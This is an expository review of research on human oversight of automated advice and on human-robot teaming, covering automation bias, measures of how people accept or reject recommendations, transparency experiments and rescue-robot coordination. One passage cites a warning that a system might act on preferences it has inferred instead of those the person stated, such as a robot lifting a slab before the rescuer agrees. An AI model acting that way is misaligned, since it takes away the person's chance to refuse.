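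An overseer who often follows a system's recommendations may be deferring to it passively, or the recommendations may be good. EDPS describes a risk-assessment tool that police in Durham introduced in 2017 to help decide which suspects could join a rehabilitation programme. Officers often followed its recommendations, which EDPS calls a classic case of automation bias. To tell which explanation applies here, someone would have to compare how often officers followed the tool when it was right and when it was wrong.

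An overseer who is too slow to prevent one error can sometimes prevent the next. The National Academies describe people as "on the loop" when a system works too fast, or handles too much data, for manual control. Nobody expects these people to intervene before an error occurs, but they may be able to turn the automation off or change how it behaves. After Heron wastes its raft on the seals, an operator who knows only that the drop was wrong may ground the aircraft. If the operator also knows that the camera software confuses seals with swimmers, they can disable automatic drops, send Heron back with a new raft, and let it keep searching.

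## Whether transparency helps people accept good advice and reject bad advice

To test whether transparency helps people judge a system's advice, researchers give people advice that is sometimes wrong, vary how much the display shows about the reasons behind it, and count what people accept. In most of these experiments, a more transparent display helps people accept good advice, but the evidence that it helps them reject bad advice is much weaker.

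### Measuring how people use advice

Suppose that over a year the coastguard's planner recommends an aircraft for 200 searches, and is right 150 times and wrong 50 times. The operator accepts or rejects each recommendation. Two rates describe the results:

Hit rate = right recommendations accepted / all right recommendations

Correct-rejection rate = wrong recommendations rejected / all wrong recommendations

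A low hit rate indicates disuse, and a low correct-rejection rate indicates misuse. Both rates are needed, because an operator who accepts everything without reading it has a perfect hit rate and a correct-rejection rate of zero.

Psychologists therefore use two further measures from signal detection theory. Sensitivity, written *d′*, measures how well a person can tell right advice from wrong. Bias, written *c*, measures how strongly they lean towards one answer whatever the advice.

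d′ = z(H) − z(F)

*c* = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

- H is the hit rate.
- F is the share of wrong recommendations that the person accepts, which is 1 minus the correct-rejection rate.
- z converts a proportion into a position on a normal curve, in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1.

A person who accepts right and wrong advice equally often has a d′ of 0. A negative *c* means that they lean towards agreeing.

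Suppose the coastguard installs a more transparent display, and the operator's hit rate rises from 80% to 90% while the correct-rejection rate stays at 60%.

| | Old display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations accepted | 120 | 135 |
| Right recommendations rejected | 30 | 15 |
| Wrong recommendations rejected | 30 | 30 |
| Wrong recommendations accepted | 20 | 20 |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.09 | 1.53 |
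| Bias (*c*) | −0.29 | −0.51 |

Sensitivity has risen by 40%, yet the operator still accepts 20 wrong recommendations. Sensitivity depends on the gap between the operator's acceptance rates for right and wrong advice, so accepting more right advice is enough to raise it.

The change in bias explains how the improvement was split between hits and correct rejections. With the same gain in sensitivity but the old bias, the operator would have had a hit rate of about 86% and a correct-rejection rate of about 68%, and would have accepted 16 wrong recommendations instead of 20.

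Leaning towards agreement is not always a mistake. Under the theory's usual assumptions, the best bias is:

Best *c* = ln(*r*) / d′

Here *r* is the number of wrong recommendations times the harm of accepting one, divided by the number of right recommendations times the harm of rejecting one. If both errors are equally harmful, *r* is 50/150 and the best *c* with the new display is −0.72, so the operator should agree slightly more often. If accepting a wrong recommendation is three times as harmful as rejecting a right one, *r* is 1 and the best *c* is 0, so the same operator agrees far too readily.

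Overall accuracy can hide this difference. With the old display, the operator makes 150 correct decisions out of 200, the same number as someone who accepts every recommendation, even though the operator accepts only 20 of the 50 wrong ones.

### Showing reasons and uncertainty

The best evidence that transparency can help people catch errors comes from an experiment in *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016). Participants directed several unmanned vehicles on missions. For each mission, a software agent recommended one plan and offered another as a backup. Participants completed eight missions with each of three displays. One display showed only the plans. Another added the agent's reasons, such as the vehicles' speed and capabilities. The fullest display also showed what the agent was uncertain about, with lines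 such as "It is uncertain how fog will affect speed".

Bhaskara gives the results for the two fuller displays and the size of each step. The plan-only figures below come from subtracting those steps.

| Display | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Plans only | 76% | 55% |
| Plans and reasons | 87% | 67% |
| Plans, reasons and uncertainty | 89% | 81% |

Adding reasons to the agent's plans raised correct acceptance by 11 percentage points and correct rejection by 12. Adding uncertainty information raised them by a further 2 and 14 points, but only the 14-point gain was reliable. Sensitivity calculated from these averages rises from about 0.8 to 1.6 and then 2.1, and participants' bias towards agreeing is smallest when the display includes all three kinds of information. Participants also trusted the agent's choices more with that display than with the plans alone,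 even though they rejected more of its wrong advice.

Participants in this experiment were well placed to catch the agent's mistakes. With each display, the agent was wrong in three of the eight missions because it had not considered outside information, such as the commander's intentions or an intelligence report, which participants received in messages. The supporting information on the display was always accurate, so participants could compare the agent's reasons with the fact it had missed. The uncertainty line may have suggested where to look.

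Each participant saw only three wrong recommendations per display, so the 14-point gain amounts to less than half a recommendation per person. The gain needs confirmation from an experiment with more wrong recommendations.

In another experiment in Bhaskara's review, Wright and colleagues had people guide a convoy with an agent that recommended route changes. Participants accepted fewer wrong recommendations when the agent gave its reasons, but this improvement disappeared when the display also showed the age of the report behind each recommendation. Bhaskara suggests that too much information may encourage complacency. The content may also matter, since a report's age, unlike the line about fog and speed, does not identify a specific doubt.

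### Two hundred missions with a fallible adviser

In the 2024 experiment by Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, people received many more wrong recommendations. Each of the 131 undergraduates chose between two uncrewed vehicles in 200 missions, a task much like the one in the study of operator-chosen displays by Tatasciore and colleagues.

Participants had up to 25 seconds for each mission, and conditions such as rain could change a vehicle's travel time, fuel use or risk of detection. The automated aid, called the Recommender, was right 75% of the time, and participants knew that it was "only reasonably reliable". They found out after each mission whether it had been right.

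The Recommender made mistakes when it left out a relevant condition or miscalculated its effect. For example, a storm might add 14 minutes to a vehicle's journey when the Recommender had added only 10. The map on both displays showed the correct figure. The basic display also showed how heavily the Recommender weighted travel time but not the figure it had used, so participants had to work out for themselves which vehicle was better. The fuller display included a graph of the Recommender's calculation with the 10 minutes marked, so participants could compare it with the map.

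In 10% of the missions where the advice was right, the Recommender had made an error that did not change which vehicle was better, so participants who rejected the advice whenever they found a mistake would sometimes have been wrong.

Each person used both displays, for 100 missions each. Tatasciore and colleagues report these averages:

| Measure | Basic display | Fuller display |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 86% | 91% |
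| Correct-rejection rate | 72% | 73% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.81 | 2.15 |
| Bias (*c*) | −0.25 | −0.39 |
| Time for a correct decision | 11.7 s | 10.7 s |

One of the paper's summary tables swaps the two hit rates, but the detailed results and statistical tests both show that the fuller display had the higher rate.

The results closely match the coastguard example. In 100 missions, participants accepted about four more right recommendations with the fuller display, but they accepted about seven wrong ones with either display. The difference in correct rejections could easily have been due to chance. The experiment could have missed a small gain in correct rejections, but probably not one as large as the 14 points Mercado and colleagues found.

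Participants' overall accuracy rose from about 82.5% to 86.5%. In 20 practice missions without the Recommender, they had been right 83% of the time and had taken about 14 seconds. The Recommender with the basic display therefore seems to have saved time without improving people's choices. This comparison is rough because the practice missions always came first, and participants may have improved afterwards.

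### Confidence labels and trust feedback

About half of the participants also saw how confident the Recommender was in its advice. "Highly confident" meant it was right 90% of the time, and "somewhat confident" meant 60%. These labels were accurate, and each appeared on half the missions.

Participants used the confidence labels but did not benefit overall. When the Recommender was somewhat confident, they accepted 87% of its right advice and rejected 74% of its wrong advice. When it was highly confident, they accepted 91% and rejected only 64%. Sensitivity was about the same in both cases (1.87 and 1.80), while bias changed from −0.23 to −0.53. Depending on the label, people became more willing or less willing to agree, but they did not get better at spotting mistakes. Over all 200 missions, the two effects roughly cancelled out.

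Tatasciore and colleagues did not find that the label and the fuller display worked better together, though they had thought low confidence might prompt people to examine the display more carefully.

The result seems to conflict with McGuirl and Sarter's icing study, in which pilots with a confidence display had fewer ice-related stalls. But the labels in the icing study were much more informative. The icing aid was right 89% of the time when its confidence was high and only 25% when it was low, so pilots could do well by rejecting all low-confidence advice, as some reported doing. In the vehicle task, the same strategy would have failed on most "somewhat confident" missions. A confidence label is most useful when it separates good advice from bad so well that people don't need to check each case.

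In *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025), a later study by Tatasciore and Loft, a more transparent display improved how accurately participants used the advice. Some participants also received feedback when their trust was inappropriate, telling them to take their time and check the display carefully. The feedback did not improve how accurately they used the advice, and the more transparent display helped with or without it.

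This fits poorly with Okamura and Yamada's finding that cues to reconsider trust can help people calibrate it. A general instruction to check carefully may be too vague to help, especially for people who already check but do not recognise the mistake when they see it.

### When the adviser is usually right

People have less reason to check a system that is right most of the time. Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023), in *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, tested whether a transparent display could counter this. They divided 193 people into four groups. Each group used a Recommender that was either 65% or 90% reliable, with one of two displays. Both displays showed the Recommender's final scores for each vehicle, and the fuller one also showed how the Recommender had calculated them.

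Participants had to choose a vehicle and judge whether the information behind each recommendation was accurate. A decision counted as a hit only if they accepted the right vehicle and judged the information correctly. This definition is stricter than the usual one, so people who agree without checking do not always score well.

The fuller display raised the average hit rate from 88% to 94% and cut the time for a correct decision from 18.0 to 13.5 seconds. People using the plainer display had fewer hits when the Recommender was less reliable, but reliability made no clear difference to hits with the fuller display. Gegoff and colleagues conclude that transparency prevented the disuse that unreliable automation can cause. However, because the definition of a hit was strict, some of the missing hits may have come from people who accepted the right vehicle but misjudged the information, which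 is not disuse.

The fuller display did not improve correct rejections. Among people using the 90% reliable Recommender, those with the fuller display rejected 65% of wrong advice, about the same as the 67% rejected by those with the plainer display. By contrast, people with the fuller display and the 65% reliable Recommender rejected 76% of wrong advice.

Gegoff and colleagues suspect that people examined the display less closely when the Recommender was more reliable. They did not track participants' eyes, so people may instead have read the information without understanding it. The drop from 76% to 65% is also uncertain. A broader test found no clear evidence that the display changed how reliability affected correct rejections, and at 90% reliability at most 12 of the 120 recommendations could be wrong.

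Fewer errors can get through in total with a more reliable system, even if people reject a smaller share of them. For example, if a person rejects 65% of 12 wrong recommendations from the more reliable system, about 4 get through, compared with about 10 if they reject 76% of 40 from a less reliable one. However, each of the more reliable system's errors is more likely to be accepted, which matters if a single error could be catastrophic.

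### Contrary results

Two studies from overlapping research groups found no gain in accuracy. In a 2021 experiment that Tatasciore and colleagues describe, Bhaskara and colleagues found that a more transparent display made people more inclined to agree with automated advice. They rejected less of the wrong advice, and their sensitivity, or ability to tell good advice from bad, fell.

The other study, *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes* (Loft, Bhaskara and colleagues, 2021), gave participants a calculator for checking each recommendation independently, but charged them for using it. With the more transparent display, participants used the calculator less often and were no more accurate.

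Loft and colleagues count the reduction in checking as a benefit because accuracy did not fall. That is reasonable if the display supplies what people would have calculated. But if the display contains the same mistake as the recommendation, people who stop using the calculator may lose their only way to find it.

When a wrong decision would cost them more money, participants checked more of the advice and rejected more of the wrong recommendations, but they also reported higher workload. This suggests that people in such experiments can often catch more errors than they do, and that how many they catch depends on their motivation as well as the information they have.

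*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found a similar gap for AI advice with written explanations. The explanations improved people's overall use of the advice, but people overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% of the time with them, a difference that could easily be chance. The paper warns against treating the overall improvement as evidence that explanations helped people tell correct advice from incorrect.

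### Why people agree more

A recommendation may change how people use the information beside it. If the Recommender has already suggested a vehicle, a participant can check the graph for confirmation and stop once it seems to support that suggestion. A participant without a recommendation has to use the graph to choose a vehicle.

*Deciphering Automation Transparency* (2025) separately varied the amount of information on the screen and whether a recommendation came with it. Both the information and the recommendations were sometimes wrong. When people had recommendations, they were worse at judging whether the information was accurate, which suggests that they examined it less closely.

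Designers still have reason to keep the recommendations, because people chose the right vehicle more often, and faster, when they had them. The additional information improved people's choices only when it came with a recommendation, even though they looked harder at the information without one.

Participants in the 2024 experiment who were unsure would also usually do better by accepting a recommendation, because right recommendations outnumbered wrong ones by three to one. A display that looks thorough may strengthen the tendency to accept, even if the person has checked only part of it. These explanations are compatible, and the experiments do not show how much each contributes.

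Differences in the kind of error may explain why Mercado and colleagues found a gain in correct rejections when most later experiments did not. Their participants could reject a plan because they knew something the agent did not. In the later experiments, participants had to find an omission or a wrong number in the agent's own calculation, often among several other figures. Comparing the agent's reasons with outside knowledge may be easier than checking its calculations. No experiment has tested this by giving the same people both kinds of error.

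### What the reviews found

Reviews of this research disagree about whether transparency improves performance in general.

| Review | Evidence | Method | Conclusion about performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bhaskara | 5 studies | Narrative | Reasons often helped; adding more information did not reliably help further |
| Van de Merwe and colleagues | 17 studies | Narrative | Promising for people who respond to proposals or supervise automation |
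| Sargent and colleagues | 81 studies | Meta-analysis | More transparency can go with more accurate use |
| Rajabiyazdi | 10 studies in one analysis, from 46 eligible experiments | Meta-analysis | No dependable average gain |

The largest review is *Meta-analysis Qualifying and Quantifying the Benefits of Automation Transparency* (Sargent, Walters and Wickens, 2023). Tatasciore and colleagues cite it among reviews that associate transparency with more accurate use of automation, without slower decisions or higher workload. Rajabiyazdi, who wrote a competing review, calls the meta-analysis's statistical conclusions partial and notes that it does not specify a basis for comparing the studies.

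Rajabiyazdi is the most sceptical, concluding that there is little evidence that designers can apply transparency as a general principle. Tatasciore and colleagues say their experiment provides "strong support" for the same principle. Both could be right, because one good result with a vehicle-selection task does not show what transparency will do in a power plant.

The disagreement is partly due to different inclusion rules. Van de Merwe and colleagues accepted peer-reviewed experiments from safety-critical work that compared degrees of transparency, regardless of what information the displays added. Rajabiyazdi required randomised controlled experiments that fitted one of three defined comparisons, and the ten-study analysis appears to cover only displays that added one type of information. The fuller display in the 2024 experiment added both reasons and projected effects, so it would not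 fit that comparison.

The reviews also differ in what they count as performance. Van de Merwe and colleagues include correct decisions, response times, fault detection, goal achievement and people's ratings of their own work. Rajabiyazdi combined measures of task performance into a single average. Neither approach measures the rejection of wrong advice separately, so a review could find a clear benefit that came entirely from faster decisions and higher hit rates.

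The tasks also varied. In six of van de Merwe and colleagues' 17 studies, people responded to proposals, as they do with the Recommender. In five they supervised automation and could intervene, and in six they only monitored it. Most of the evidence for better accuracy comes from people responding to proposals, where the display shows much of the calculation they need. A person watching a robot while looking for threats has less use for the robot's reasons, and one such study found that transparency had little effect on how many threats people detected.

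The statistical methods also serve different purposes. A narrative review can infer a trend from several studies that found an improvement. Rajabiyazdi used a random-effects analysis, which assumes that the true effect differs between studies and estimates the average. Rajabiyazdi's average was inconclusive, which is compatible with large benefits in some tasks and harm in others.

Ten studies are also too few to identify which tasks benefit from transparency. When Rajabiyazdi grouped them by whether people had one, two or several tasks, two of the groups contained only two studies each. Rajabiyazdi had not yet assessed the quality of the studies or checked whether researchers had left disappointing results unpublished. Unpublished failures would make the true average effect lower than the published one, and would affect the more optimistic reviews too.

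Rajabiyazdi's own experiment also found no evidence that explanations improved reliance, trust, performance or workload. Twenty-four chemical engineering students judged the condition of parts in a hydraulic system with help from a machine-learning model. The display explained the model's decisions by showing how much weight it gave each measurement, the rules it followed, or both. With so few participants, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect.

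The evidence is consistent enough to conclude that people choosing between proposals tend to make better use of correct advice when a well-designed display shows the reasons for it. It would be unsafe to assume that they will also reject more wrong advice, or that the benefit will carry over to other kinds of work.

### Catching errors when they are rare

An overseer protects people from harm mainly by correctly rejecting bad advice. Higher hit rates also help, since an operator who wrongly rejects Heron may send an aircraft that cannot see the boat in the dark. But accepting good advice more often doesn't prevent harm when the system's advice is bad. An organisation that relies on human oversight should therefore measure correct rejections separately, not just sensitivity or overall accuracy.

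The experiments probably overstate the share of errors that overseers would catch in ordinary work. In most of them, between 10% and 40% of the advice was wrong, and participants often learned after each decision whether it had been right. A deployed system may be wrong far less often, and its errors may go unnoticed for weeks. If Gegoff and colleagues are right that people check reliable systems less, overseers could reject a smaller share of wrong advice at work than participants did in the laboratory.

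Two changes raised correct rejections in these studies: showing specific uncertainties, as Mercado and colleagues did, and raising the stakes, as Loft and colleagues did. Low-confidence labels also made people reject more wrong advice, but they made people reject more right advice too. The labels are still worthwhile if accepting a bad recommendation does much more harm than rejecting a good one. When deciding whether to drop Heron's only raft, the coastguard might accept several unnecessary delays to prevent one wasted raft. It probably would not accept that many delays when choosing between two similar aircraft.

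Testing whether a display helps operators reject bad advice requires many wrong recommendations. If the coastguard's planner were wrong once in 100 searches, an operator who handled 200 searches a year would see about two errors, far too few to show whether a new display helped. Even with 50 errors, an operator who would reject 60% of them in the long run could easily score anywhere from 46% to 74%. The coastguard would have to run drills with several operators, mixing known errors in among good recommendations and keeping the errors rare enough that operators didn't come to expect them.

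## Understanding and prediction in cooperative work

In cooperative work, each party's next step depends on the other's, whereas an operator who accepts or rejects a recommendation can then move on to the next case. Suppose a robot holds up a concrete slab while a rescuer puts a prop under it. To work safely, the rescuer needs to know, before reaching in, how long the robot will hold on, and the robot needs a signal that the prop is in place before it lets go.

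A human supervisor needs to understand and predict what the system does. A human partner needs this too, but the system also needs some information about what the partner is doing and will do next. The linguist Herbert Clark compared playing a solo with a duet. A pianist may press the same keys in both, but in a duet has to coordinate the timing with another player.

### What a team player has to do

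Klein, Woods and colleagues (2004), in *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a "Team Player" in Joint Human-Agent Activity*, start from what people need in order to work together:

- A "Basic Compact": an agreement, often unspoken, to work towards shared goals and to give notice before dropping out.
- Mutual predictability: each can foresee the others' actions well enough to plan their own.
- Mutual directability: each can change what the others do as conditions change.
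- Common ground: the parties share relevant knowledge, beliefs and assumptions, and repair them when they drift apart.

A driver rushing someone to hospital may break the usual agreement between road users, but switching on the hazard lights at least warns others not to expect normal driving.

Teammates need more than a shared display to establish common ground. At an Army exercise that Klein and colleagues watched, a critical event appeared on a large display that everyone could see. The brigade commander couldn't tell whether one of his staff had noticed it, so he called to check.

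The paper turns these requirements into ten challenges for machines. Besides joining a compact and being predictable and directable, a machine should reveal its status and intentions, interpret people's signals, model what they are trying to do, negotiate goals, plan jointly, help manage attention, and limit the effort of coordination.

Some requirements for cooperative work conflict with each other. A system that adapts to its operator's working style becomes harder to predict, so the operator may be reluctant to adapt in return. Signals improve predictability, but people need time to send and read them. Klein and colleagues also describe automation that silently compensates for ice on a wing until it nears the limit of its authority, then suddenly hands control to the crew. The usual remedy is an alarm at a fixed threshold, which tends to sound too early or too late.

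### Interdependence

*How to make automated systems team players* (Christoffersen and Woods, 2002) says that designers must build in observability and directability from the beginning. *Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014) treats predictability as a third requirement and offers a method for working out how much of each a team needs.

Johnson and colleagues' method starts from interdependence, the relationships that two or more parties rely on to manage their dependencies in joint activity. A dependency is hard if one party can't do the job without the other, as when an object is too heavy for a robot to lift alone. It is soft if help is optional but makes the work faster or more reliable, as when a colleague mentions that it has started to rain. Johnson and colleagues think that handling soft dependencies well often separates great teams from good ones, though this is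 their impression, not a measurement.

To support a dependency, the parties may need:

- Observability: each can see the relevant parts of the other's status and of what the other knows about the task, the team and the surroundings.
- Predictability: each acts predictably enough for the other to rely on it when planning. This includes legible motion, from which a partner can infer the goal.
- Directability: each can influence the other, whether by a command, a suggestion or a warning.

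Observability gives people the information they need to understand and predict the system. Directability is separate from transparency, because a rescuer could know exactly what a robot was about to do but have no way to stop it.

Johnson and colleagues illustrate the method with a robot built by Terrence Fong. The robot could steer around obstacles but could not always tell whether it could drive through one. A person could judge this from a picture. The person had to see the obstacle (observability), and the person's answer had to change the robot's route (directability). The robot also had to ask reliably before going on (predictability). Fong met all three needs with a handheld screen that showed the obstacle and a yes-or-no question. If nobody answered in time, the robot decided for itself.

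### Clearing rubble together

The same reasoning can show what a rescuer and a robot need from each other in a collapsed building. Suppose the robot can lift a slab and hold it for 90 seconds before its motors overheat, but can't reliably tell whether the slab is supporting anything else. The rescuer can judge that, and can place a prop in 60 seconds, but can't lift the slab.

| Dependency | What the robot has to show | What the rescuer has to show | How each can direct the other |
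|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a slab | Which slab it will lift next | Whether that slab is safe to move | The rescuer can pick another slab |
| Lifting it | When the slab will move, and which way | That their hands and feet are clear | Either can stop the lift |
| Propping it up | How much longer it can hold | How long the prop will take, and when it is in place | The rescuer can delay; the robot can ask to lower the slab |
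| Carrying debris along one path | Its route, and when it will set off | Where they are about to walk | The rescuer can send the robot another way |
| Listening for survivors (soft) | Where its microphones picked up tapping | That they are about to start a saw | Either can ask for quiet |

The propping step shows why a rescuer needs to know more than the robot's current state. Suppose a prop takes 60 seconds to place, and the rescuer arrives with one when the robot has been holding the slab for 50 seconds and can hold it for only 40 more. If the display reads *Holding*, the rescuer may start, and the robot will have to let go 20 seconds before the prop is in place. If it reads *Holding: 40 seconds left*, the rescuer can wait while the robot lowers the slab and cools its motors. If the robot also has the propping time, it can warn a rescuer who misreads the countdown.

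Solving one dependency can create another. Johnson and colleagues give the example of a blind person who relies on a guide dog to get around but then has to tell the dog where to go. Similarly, once the rescuer relies on the countdown, the robot has to correct it promptly if the motors heat up faster than expected.

Designers can also use the table to decide what to leave out, such as the current in each motor or the routes the robot rejected, because the rescuer's next step doesn't depend on them. Johnson and colleagues aim for only as much observability, predictability and directability as the chosen relationships need. This gives designers a way to rank the long lists of information that researchers recommend. An item belongs on the display if somebody's next step depends on it. But the method covers only the dependencies that designers think of, and a designer who never imagined a slab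 cracking in mid-air would not provide a way to report it.

### A test in a robotics competition

Johnson and colleagues used their method in a 2013 competition run by DARPA, the US defence research agency. Teams remotely operated a simulated humanoid robot with a communication delay of at least half a second. The robot had to walk over rough ground, drive a car and connect a hose. Their team came first of 26, with 52 points out of 60. The runner-up scored 39.

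The method may not have caused the win, since the teams differed in many other ways, including how well their robots walked. The history of one feature is more informative. The team recorded a successful grasp of the hose as a script for the robot to replay. The robot couldn't check its own grip, and the replay gave the operator no chance to check it either, which led to many failures.

The team then made the script run one step at a time and showed the operator each action in advance. The operator could now see and predict what the robot would do, but if a step went wrong, they could only abort the script and write a new one. In the final version, the operator could also change, repeat or skip a step. Over five runs of the hose task, the team used 50 scripts, and half of them ran without intervention. Eight scripts failed, and the operator recovered each time. The paper gives no failure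 counts for the earlier versions, so it doesn't show how much each change helped.

*From testbeds to high-stakes work* (2026), a review of human-AI teaming, concludes from studies of robots and drones that good teamwork depended more on keeping a meaningful role for the person than on making the machine as independent as possible.

### Shared awareness

For their plans to fit together, the rescuer and the robot need compatible pictures of the situation. A framework from the U.S. Department of Defense has each teammate form a picture of itself, of its teammate and of the team. With the task added, the rescuer needs to be aware of three things:

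- The task: which slabs are safe to move, and which areas the team has searched.
- The teammate: what the robot is doing, how long it can hold, and what it can't detect.
- The teamwork: who is doing which job, who is waiting for whom, and who can call a halt.

Two partners can agree about the task and still fail at the teamwork. If the rescuer and the robot both recognize that the north room needs searching, but each plans for the other to do it, neither will search it.

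Teammates can share awareness without having identical knowledge. *Visioning Human–Agentic AI Teaming* (Lou, Lu and colleagues, 2026) explains that their situation awareness must be aligned closely enough for them to coordinate, and that how much they must share depends on how interdependent their tasks are. People usually build this alignment through training, briefings and shared experience, comparing what they expected with what happened.

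Lou and colleagues doubt that this process will work as well with AI agents that revise their own plans. Such an agent may change course during a task, not only after an update. They argue that repeated exchanges could then amplify a disagreement instead of correcting it. They also warn that people may lose real oversight even while they and the AI share an awareness of the situation. These are arguments for future research, and the paper includes no experiment on how often this happens.

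Teammates can also agree and both be wrong. If the robot labels a slab as loose and the rescuer accepts the label without looking, they agree, but the slab may still be holding up the ceiling.

### Two-way transparency

*Designing for Bi-Directional Transparency in Human-AI-Robot-Teaming*, by Holder, Huang and colleagues, applies transparency in both directions. People and AI agents should each be able to get the information they need about the team and the work, understand it, and predict what will happen next.

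For this, the system needs a model of the person. The rubble robot might use a camera to estimate whether the rescuer's hands are clear and a wristband to estimate fatigue. Lyons, whose scheme includes the state of the human, suggests that a robot could offer help when it detects frustration or take over if a person's fatigue becomes dangerous.

Such estimates can be wrong, so the system should also show the person what it has inferred. Suppose the rescuer steps back to fetch a hammer, and the robot infers that the prop is finished. A display reading *Prop in place. Lowering in 5 seconds* gives the rescuer a chance to correct the mistake before the slab starts to come down.

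Two-way transparency takes up the person's attention, since what the robot has inferred about them is another thing to monitor. In Military Embedded Systems, a trade publication, Jessie Chen calls two-way transparency conceptually straightforward but challenging to implement in real time. Designers have to support it without overwhelming the person. Holder and colleagues note that far fewer studies have examined the flow of information from people to AI than from AI to people.

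The other drawback is the loss of privacy. A wristband that helps the robot pace its work also records how tired each rescuer was, and an employer could use that record in a dispute about performance. Rescuers who fear this may leave the wristband off, and the robot would then have less information about them than if it had asked. The rescue service could delete the readings after each shift. It could also do without them and have the robot estimate workload from the demands of the task, as the Army's software did, although the robot would then miss tiredness caused by poor sleep. For many dependencies, a button such as *Prop in place* is enough, and pressing it is a clearer signal than posture.

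Lou and colleagues also warn that a system modeling its partner may act on preferences it has inferred instead of those the person has stated. If the robot starts lifting early because this rescuer usually agrees, the rescuer loses the chance to refuse.

### Silent, reporting and explaining robots

In *The influence of interdependence and a transparent or explainable communication style*, Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman (2022) tested how much a robot should communicate when people depend on it more or less. Seventy-two participants each worked with a simulated robot called RescueBot to find eight victims and deliver them in a set order within 10 minutes.

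Each participant worked with one of four versions of the robot. The silent robot communicated only when it needed help. The reporting robot, "transparent" in Verhagen's narrower sense, sent messages such as *Moving to area 3*. The explaining robot added a reason, such as *to pick up the elderly man*. The adaptive robot gave most explanations only once and sent fewer messages in the last five minutes.

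Everyone did the task twice. With low interdependence, the person and the robot each had four victims and a separate place to deliver them. With high interdependence, they shared all eight victims and one delivery point. The robot also could not carry critically injured adults or tell injured boys from girls, so it had to ask for help.

Participants trusted all three communicating robots more than the silent one, but explanations did not reliably raise trust above reports alone, nor did they reliably improve participants' ratings of their own understanding of the robot. The table gives average scores for awareness, which the researchers measured by pausing the task to ask participants about the robot, and for self-rated workload on a scale of 0 to 100.

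| Robot | Awareness, low interdependence | Awareness, high interdependence | Workload, low interdependence | Workload, high interdependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent | 18% | 56% | 39 | 45 |
| Reporting | 42% | 59% | 35 | 39 |
| Adaptive | 44% | 69% | 34 | 37 |
| Explaining | 47% | 71% | 30 | 37 |

With low interdependence, people had better awareness with every communicating robot than with the silent one, whose partners did no better than chance. With high interdependence, only the explaining robot gave people reliably better awareness than the silent one. Communication style had no reliable effect on workload or team performance. With 18 people per robot, the experiment could have missed modest differences.

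Verhagen and colleagues suggest that people pay more attention to a robot when they depend on it, which would explain why awareness rose so much. But the awareness questions also changed. With high interdependence, two of the eight were about which victims the robot couldn't carry or identify, and even the silent robot revealed this by asking for help. Only the low-interdependence task included a question about the robot's next action. The higher scores therefore don't show that people got better at predicting the robot.

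In a study by Verhagen and colleagues, high interdependence lowered trust and team performance and raised workload. Earlier studies they cite found that greater interdependence improved performance and people's feelings about the work. The results probably differ because Verhagen and colleagues increased interdependence partly by making the robot less capable, which also made the job harder and may have led people to trust the robot less.

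The explanations seem to have helped people divide the work. Participants left more of the victims they had found for the robot to rescue when it gave explanations than when it was silent. An explanation such as *To pick up the elderly man* gives the robot's reason and lets the participant predict what it will do on arrival, so the participant can go elsewhere.

Awareness was also more strongly related to team performance when the two depended more on each other. Under high interdependence, an awareness score 10 percentage points higher was associated with team performance 2.7 points higher, compared with 1 point higher under low interdependence. This is a correlation, and people who were good at the game may have scored well on both measures. Verhagen's later thesis reports first evidence that acting jointly with a machine helps people calibrate their trust in it.

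### Guidance from a language model

A partner that communicates in ordinary sentences also competes for the person's visual attention. In *LLM-Mediated Human-AI Interaction in Search and Rescue*, Oveisi and Manjunatha (2026) tracked where 13 people looked while they searched a simulated building for victims. Each person did three trials of up to 15 minutes, one alone and two with a language model acting as a radio coordinator.

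Victims lost health over time, and the game normally hid how much they had left. In the trials with the model, players could press a key to see the victims' health for 5 seconds and get an instruction on where to go. Players earned 10 points for rescuing a healthy victim, lost 10 for picking up a decoy, and lost 20 for picking up a dead victim.

With the model, people rescued about two more victims per 100 moves and scored more points, but did not reliably save more victims in total. The extra points probably came largely from making fewer mistakes that lost points. Because each request also revealed the victims' health, the experiment can't show how much of the gain came from the model's advice, and a plain health display might have produced much of it.

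People looked less at the building and more at the chat window when they had the model. The time "novices" spent looking at the building fell by 0.18, apparently as a share of viewing time, compared with about 0.07 for "experts". Experts also moved their eyes around more. Oveisi and Manjunatha interpret this as a "verification loop", in which experts kept checking the guidance against the scene while novices relied on it passively.

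The researchers chose these experts, who were not experienced rescuers, by how well the 13 participants had tracked moving objects and found shapes in two attention tests. The result may therefore mean that people with more attention to spare can read advice and still watch their surroundings.

Novices looked at the building less than experts did, but the two groups did not reliably differ in performance. However, the study was not designed to test incorrect guidance, which the researchers leave for future work. The model was also prompted to leave out its reasoning, so people could check an instruction only by looking at the building.

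### Is it a teammate?

Calling a robot a teammate may encourage people to trust it as they would a colleague, and may blur who is responsible when something goes wrong. Both dangers are worth taking seriously because, as Lou and colleagues argue, shared norms and accountability restrain human teammates, even though they too can behave unexpectedly. A rescuer knows they will have to answer for dropping a slab on a colleague, which gives them a reason to be careful that a robot lacks.

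Lyons cites evidence that people shift blame towards machines. In one study, people held a robot more accountable for its mistakes than they would an object such as a toaster. In another, Kim and Hinds found that helping people understand why a robot had behaved unexpectedly led them to blame the robot more and other people less, and the effect was stronger when the robot was more autonomous. Transparency could therefore draw attention away from the people who designed or deployed the machine. Neither study isolates the effect of calling a robot a "teammate", which would require giving people the same robot under different labels.

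Comparing a machine with a person can also make people trust it too little. Holder and colleagues report that users judge AI very harshly when it makes a mistake no human would make, such as labelling a flagpole as a person. The same system might be reliable at tasks that people find hard.

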